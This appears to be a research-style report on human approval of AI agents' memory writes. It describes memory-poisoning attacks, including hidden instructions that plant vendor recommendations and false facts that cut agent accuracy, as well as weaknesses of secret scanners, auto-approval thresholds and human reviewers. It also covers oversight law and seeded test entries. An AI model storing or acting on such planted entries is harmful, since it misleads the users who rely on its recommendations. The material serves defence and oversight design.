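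In one set of tests, the defence succeeded 88.4% of the time when the software checked entries at every stage and 65.0% when it used the same score only at retrieval. However, the defence learned from the benchmark's correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have, and some of its patterns match answers to multiple-choice questions. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their weights are the best.

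An entry's origin and its conflicts with existing entries seem to be more useful than its wording for deciding whether it should wait for approval. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, in an agent's memory. These statements made up 1.2% of the store and reduced the agent's accuracy on a memory test from 85% to 30%. A filter that checked each entry's wording caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test but refused none of 360 false statements.

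In *MemPoison*, a consistency check before storage reduced the share of cases in which planted memories changed the agent's behaviour from 62.6% to 20.1%, and accuracy without planted memories fell by less than one percentage point. The check was weaker against entries that became harmful only in combination or in a particular situation. Planted material from tools and other agents caused more harm than planted material from the user, which supports treating those two sources more strictly.

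Secrets are the best case for automatic blocking because many access keys have a recognisable format. NVIDIA's NemoClaw software checks memory writes for 14 patterns before they reach the disk and reports to the agent which ones it found, according to *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys it sees*. This is NVIDIA's own description and gives no measured catch rate. Scanners designed for code files can miss a key in a short note because they rely on the surrounding file, according to the pkg.go.dev documentation for mnemos, a small memory tool. Mnemos therefore has its own patterns, and it never repeats the secret in its error message. An ordinary phrase used as a password would probably get past either scanner.

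Rules that automatically approve low-risk requests are more common for actions than for memory. Microsoft's *Agent Harness* (2026) shows how to build a finance assistant that can read files and make simulated trades under $1,000 without asking. The assistant must still get approval before saving or deleting a file or making a larger trade. The example rule checks each trade separately, so fifty trades of $900 would all go through without approval.

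The same assistant can use a Microsoft service that stores facts such as "prefers low-risk ETFs" without an approval step. If the service wrongly recorded that the user likes risky investments, the assistant might propose unsuitable trades, and the small ones would go through without a prompt. An operator who accepts small actions automatically therefore has more reason to review the memories that influence them.

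Wang and colleagues found other triggers in their survey. Cursor prompts for approval when its risk estimate exceeds a threshold, and Codex does so when an action would leave its sandbox. A memory gate could work like the sandbox, accepting entries that stay within one project and requiring approval before they become available elsewhere.

### Entries in the wrong row

A memory entry that looks like a fact can act as an instruction. Microsoft (2026) reports many real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, often for commercial gain. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant store the claim that "Relecloud is the best cloud infrastructure provider to recommend for enterprise investments". Weeks later, the assistant recommends Relecloud and the company signs a contract worth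 millions.

Software that sorted this sentence by its grammar would probably treat it as a fact about a supplier and store it without approval. A better test is what the agent would do differently with the entry in memory. If the entry would lead the agent to recommend a purchase, skip a check or stop asking a question, it should be treated like an instruction. As with standing permissions, the agent that proposed the entry shouldn't classify it.

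Sorting mistakes limit what even a perfect reviewer can catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 daily entries are permissions and the software labels 10% of them low-risk. Five permissions a day then get little or no review. The operator could have the software send doubtful entries to a person, but if that included 5% of the other 950, the reviewer would get about 48 more entries a day. At 2 minutes each, the extra entries would take 1.6 hours to review and could cause the reviewer to miss more problems in the real permissions.

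People may also disagree about which entries are risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in each of three roles, and it labelled 87 safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. Although these weren't human judgements, a company and its employees could easily disagree too.

The table also classifies entries one at a time, so "The checkout form is now on the home page" would pass as a checkable project fact even if it would be dangerous in combination with other entries. A second check just before an agent takes a high-risk action gives the operator another chance to catch such combinations.

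Stricter treatment can keep useful entries out of memory. Karunanidhi ranked everything from untrusted sources lower in the agent's searches. When most of the untrusted material was harmless and the answers came from trusted sources, this raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. When the answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the search found no relevant entries for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. An agent whose main job is reading supplier websites or customer emails would have much the same problem.

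Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many search results can come from untrusted sources instead of penalising each one, but hasn't built this. Before entries from untrusted sources are saved, an operator can hold them for review in a digest and block only secrets and clear attacks. A reviewer can still accept a useful entry from the digest, but if it is blocked, nobody may notice it's missing. Reviewing a small random sample of blocked entries, with any secrets hidden, would show how often the rules block entries by mistake.

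## Does mandatory approval give real oversight or only the appearance of it?

An operator can make approval compulsory for every memory write, or only for risky kinds such as permissions, and remove the setting that turns approval off. People argue for such a rule partly on the basis of rights and partly because they expect it to keep bad entries out. The argument from rights can hold even if approval doesn't keep bad entries out.

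### The case for requiring approval

An agent's memory can hold a person's habits, plans, health and opinions. A user who has to approve each entry knows what the agent has recorded, which has some value even if every entry is accurate. The developers interviewed for *MemoSync* all wanted to be asked first. But many entries are about someone else. If a manager's agent proposes the entry "Anna is on sick leave until March", the manager can approve or reject it, but Anna has no say.

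Users can also correct claims that nobody else can judge, such as the decision that an agent wrongly credited to Philip Ward. This is a strong argument for user approval of memories about preferences and past decisions, but a weak one for technical lessons.

Recording who approved each entry also creates accountability. If the log shows that the team lead approved an entry, a colleague can ask why, and a reviewer who expects that question may take more care. Mandatory approval may also improve the entries, because when a person has to judge them, developers have a reason to make agents write short, specific claims with a source. Nobody seems to have tested this last effect.

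Other safeguards leave gaps that a person might fill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that someone has to supervise a flexible agent while it works, because developers can't list in advance everything it might do and people who check only its outputs miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% already relied mainly on human evaluation.

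### Green's study of oversight policies

All of this except the point about rights assumes that people can do the job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee software used in government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. He then compared what they expect of people with research on how people behave.

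Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software. An agency can get around such a rule by having someone sign off on whatever the software recommends. Another 14 stress that a person keeps discretion. Green cites evidence that people often defer to software (automation bias) and often make the decision worse when they overrule it. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

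The remaining seven policies require "meaningful" involvement, but none defines it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the software and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most reviewers can already disagree, that explanations often increase trust in wrong answers, and that automation bias persists even after training.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make people comfortable with software they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, it needs to be good enough for the job.

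A memory gate could do damage in the same way. Suppose that an operator who trusts the gate lets agents store material from web pages and emails, and that this multiplies the number of harmful proposals by $g$. With a catch rate of $c$, the store ends up with fewer harmful entries than it would have had without the gate only if

$$g\,(1-c) < 1$$

If reviewers catch 15% of harmful entries, the gate reduces the number that reach memory only if $g$, the factor by which harmful proposals increase, stays below about 1.18. An operator who relaxes other controls enough to raise harmful proposals by 20% would be slightly worse off than with no gate and the old controls. If reviewers catch 76%, harmful proposals could quadruple and the operator would still be better off.

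### Who gets the blame

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how, after an accident, people in such a system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Elish compares these people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information,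 and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for some time.

Green describes a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

These cases were chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. But an approval log could easily lead to misplaced blame. Suppose the memory entry "The user has approved deployments without tests" leads to a failed release. The log records the team lead as the approver. It may not record that the screen left out the user's original message, or that the entry was number 212 of 300 that morning. With a personal assistant, the vendor could point out that the user approved the entry themselves.

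A fuller log would help assign responsibility more fairly. It could record what the screen displayed, how long the entry was open and how many other entries were waiting. The operator chose these conditions, so an investigator could see when the approval gate was at fault and when a reviewer ignored clear evidence.

### What defenders can reply

Green's argument depends partly on agencies adopting software because it predicts better than their staff, and then asking the same staff to find its mistakes. For many memory entries, users know more than the agent, because they know what they decided and the agent is guessing. The argument applies more strongly to an entry about why a payment test fails, where the agent may have read far more of the code than the reviewer.

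Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by software that scores the risk to children. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when the screen linked the relevant facts as when it showed only a short description. That suggests that showing reviewers better evidence can make a weak check useful, at least when half of the requests are unsafe.

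Defenders can also point out that catching few errors is better than catching none, provided that nobody relaxes other controls because of it. Green proposes that an agency justify its use of the software in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public review and approve the justification before the software goes into use. He doesn't recommend removing people from the process.

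An operator could apply the same principle on a smaller scale by not letting agents store permissions until a test shows that reviewers catch a stated share of the bad ones. The test has to use the operator's own agent and reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

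### What the law requires

None of the European or UK rules below requires a person to approve every memory write. They apply to certain AI systems and certain decisions about people, so they are relevant to an agent's memory only if it is part of such a system or is used in such a decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk,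 the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, with exceptions for policing and border control.

The article also names automation bias, and it requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too heavily on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. Awareness may not be enough, given Green's evidence that the bias persists after training. A banner reminding reviewers to check carefully could make them aware of the problem without raising the catch rate.

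As of October 2026, these duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2018 guidance that Green quotes, European regulators said that human oversight counts only if it is meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

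In February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that make such decisions easier to automate, subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what this involves in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should:

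- review the decision at a point where they can still change it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The draft applies these criteria to every significant decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Reviewing a random sample may therefore be sensible for low-risk memory entries but inadequate for decisions about benefits or job applications. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expects the final guidance later in 2026. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

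Suppose a recruitment agent proposes the memory entry "Applicants with gaps in their employment tend to leave early", a manager approves it in March, and the agent uses it in June to reject an applicant. Under UK law, the rejection is the decision that needs human involvement. The ICO's draft says that designing or building a system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a person. Approving the entry in March probably wouldn't count either, for the same reason, although the draft doesn't mention agent memory.

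### Five tests of meaningful review

Operators who are not legally required to do this can still use the same ideas to test whether an approval gate works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists conditions for effective human review of software, with something to measure for each. The table adapts several of them to memory writes and adds another condition, that the reviewer has the power to refuse.

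| Test | What to measure | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Median time per entry, compared with how long a careful check takes | Reviewers spend 7 seconds on entries that take 2 minutes to check |
| Access to evidence | Share of requests that show the source message and related entries | The reviewer sees only the agent's reason |
| Competence | Catch rate when the reviewer works without time pressure or AI help | An office manager approves claims about a payment test |
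| Power to refuse | Extra steps, delays and criticism that follow a rejection | Approval takes one click, while rejection requires a written reason |
| Catch rate | Share of known bad entries that the reviewer rejects | The reviewer rejects 6 of 40 |

An approval gate could pass the first four tests and still fail the last, since a reviewer with time, evidence, skill and authority may not be paying attention. But the first four help explain a bad result. If reviewers catch most bad entries in an unhurried trial but few in their normal work, more training won't help much.

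Reviewers can face consequences for rejecting an entry even without a formal penalty. Their colleagues may complain, for example, if the rejection means the agent repeats an error all afternoon. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must have the authority to override an AI system and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

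The same guidance said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a high approval rate doesn't by itself show poor review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* claims that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing at all, but this holds only over a long period. At an error rate of 1%, a batch of 100 entries contains no errors 37% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of rejections would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good entries.

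### Seeding the queue with known bad entries

*Looks Fine to Me* separates three things that people call oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful reviewers believe they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence. Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted. An operator can learn about perceived oversight from a questionnaire and behavioural oversight from the log, but needs planted errors to measure effective oversight.

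A seeded test entry is a known bad entry that the operator places in the review queue and never stores. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 of them over several weeks and rejects 6. The measured catch rate is 6/40, or 15%. Forty is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a measured rate $\hat{c}$ from $n$ tests, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{c} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{c}(1-\hat{c})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

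If a reviewer catches 6 of 40 bad entries, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is roughly 7% to 29%. This is enough to reject the claim that the reviewer catches half of the bad entries. If the reviewer then catches 12 of the next 40 with a new display, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference, so the result doesn't show that the display helped. With 60 caught out of 400, the interval narrows to between 12% and 19%.

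The interval accounts only for chance, not for test entries being easier or harder than real ones. A total of 40 tests can also hide large differences between types of entry. If 10 of the tests were outdated entries and the reviewer caught none, the true catch rate for that type could still be as high as about 26%.

The operator also has to count how many good entries the reviewer rejects. A second person could estimate that number by checking a sample of the rejections.

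### False threat images at airports

Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for years. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the false item.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. False items appeared in 2.9% of images. The researchers compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same staff. Screeners who caught more of the false items were also more likely to catch the real ones, so the scores are useful. But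 they overstated how well screeners detected real items, because screeners caught 79% of those, a smaller share than of the false ones.

It took about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. The researchers found that a standard formula predicts well how reliability changes when the number of tests is multiplied by $k$:

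$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

If memory tests behaved like airport tests, 40 of them would give a reliability of about 0.48, so roughly half of the variation between reviewers' scores would be due to chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took an average of 214 tests. A memory reviewer who reads 100 entries a day, 3 of them tests, would need about 71 working days to reach that number. An operator should therefore be slow to judge individual reviewers, but can judge the gate as a whole much sooner by pooling everyone's results.

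Test items also make threats less rare, which is one reason airports use them. In the earlier signal-detection model, when 1% of entries were bad, a reviewer who counted all mistakes equally did best by catching only about 10% of the bad ones. If the reviewer minds missing a test entry as much as missing a real bad one, adding 30 test entries to a queue of 1,000 raises the best catch rate to about 27%, but the reviewer also rejects about 5 good entries. The measured rate would then apply to a reviewer who expects tests, and it could fall again if the operator stopped using them.

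### Making test entries realistic

The fake threats projected into X-ray images to test baggage screeners sometimes look wrong. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 such images to 83 professional screeners. Odd angles affected about one image in six and made threats easier to detect. The researchers estimate that without them, the miss rate at the airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so imperfect tests can still be useful.

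Fake memory entries used to test reviewers could be easier to spot than real errors. An attentive reviewer would recognize a test entry that mentions a project the agent has never worked on or links to a conversation that doesn't exist. A better method is to change a real entry so that it no longer matches its source. The software could take "The user allowed one release without tests", change it to "The user has approved deployments without tests", and show the user's real message, "Skip the tests this once". The reviewer can catch the error by reading the message, and nobody has to invent something the user said. This wouldn't test whether reviewers notice outdated entries or dangerous combinations of entries, which need separate tests.

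Someone also has to confirm that each test entry is bad. Qi and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about difficult candidates, so at least two people should agree that an entry is bad before it counts against a reviewer. The operator also needs a steady supply of new test entries. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

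### Keeping reviewers' trust

The airport's screeners knew that the system was testing them. The operator should likewise tell memory reviewers that some entries are tests, but not which ones. If reviewers found out by accident, they might reasonably conclude that the operator wanted to catch them making mistakes, and might distrust the rest of the queue.

Instant feedback also has a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who encounters threats only as tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no test is present. A memory reviewer who rejects a suspicious entry and then learns it wasn't a test might likewise reverse a correct decision. The software could instead show the results only after the reviewer has committed to every decision in a digest.

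The results shouldn't be delayed much longer than that, because someone who approves a false claim about their own past decision may come to believe it or repeat it to the agent in a later session. Test entries are probably easier to justify in a company, where review is part of someone's job, than in a personal assistant whose owner didn't ask to be tested.

### Keeping test entries out of memory

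A reviewer will approve many of the tests, so the software must make approving them harmless. A memory gate could copy Anthropic's experiment with planted commands and change only how a real proposal appears on screen. It would then have to discard the reviewer's decision and show them the real entry later, as airports do with the real bag after a test.

The alternative is to add separate test entries to the queue, which is simpler but riskier if they are stored with real proposals. In memorywire, where staged writes share a table with live memory, a test entry would become a real memory as soon as someone approved it. The operator should keep tests in a store with no connection to the agent's memory and have the review screen merge the two lists only for display.

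Copies of test writes can also spread through the approval log. An agent that reads the log could conclude that a person approved untested deployments, and a learning loop could count approved tests as evidence for a standing permission. Both need a version of the log without the tests, and the gate's approval rate should exclude them too.

After each round, the operator can search live memory for the wording of every test entry. An exact match would mean the separation had failed. A model may have reworded an entry, so someone should also look for new entries on the same subject. If a test entry got through, the operator has to delete it and everything derived from it, and stop adding test entries until the leak is fixed.
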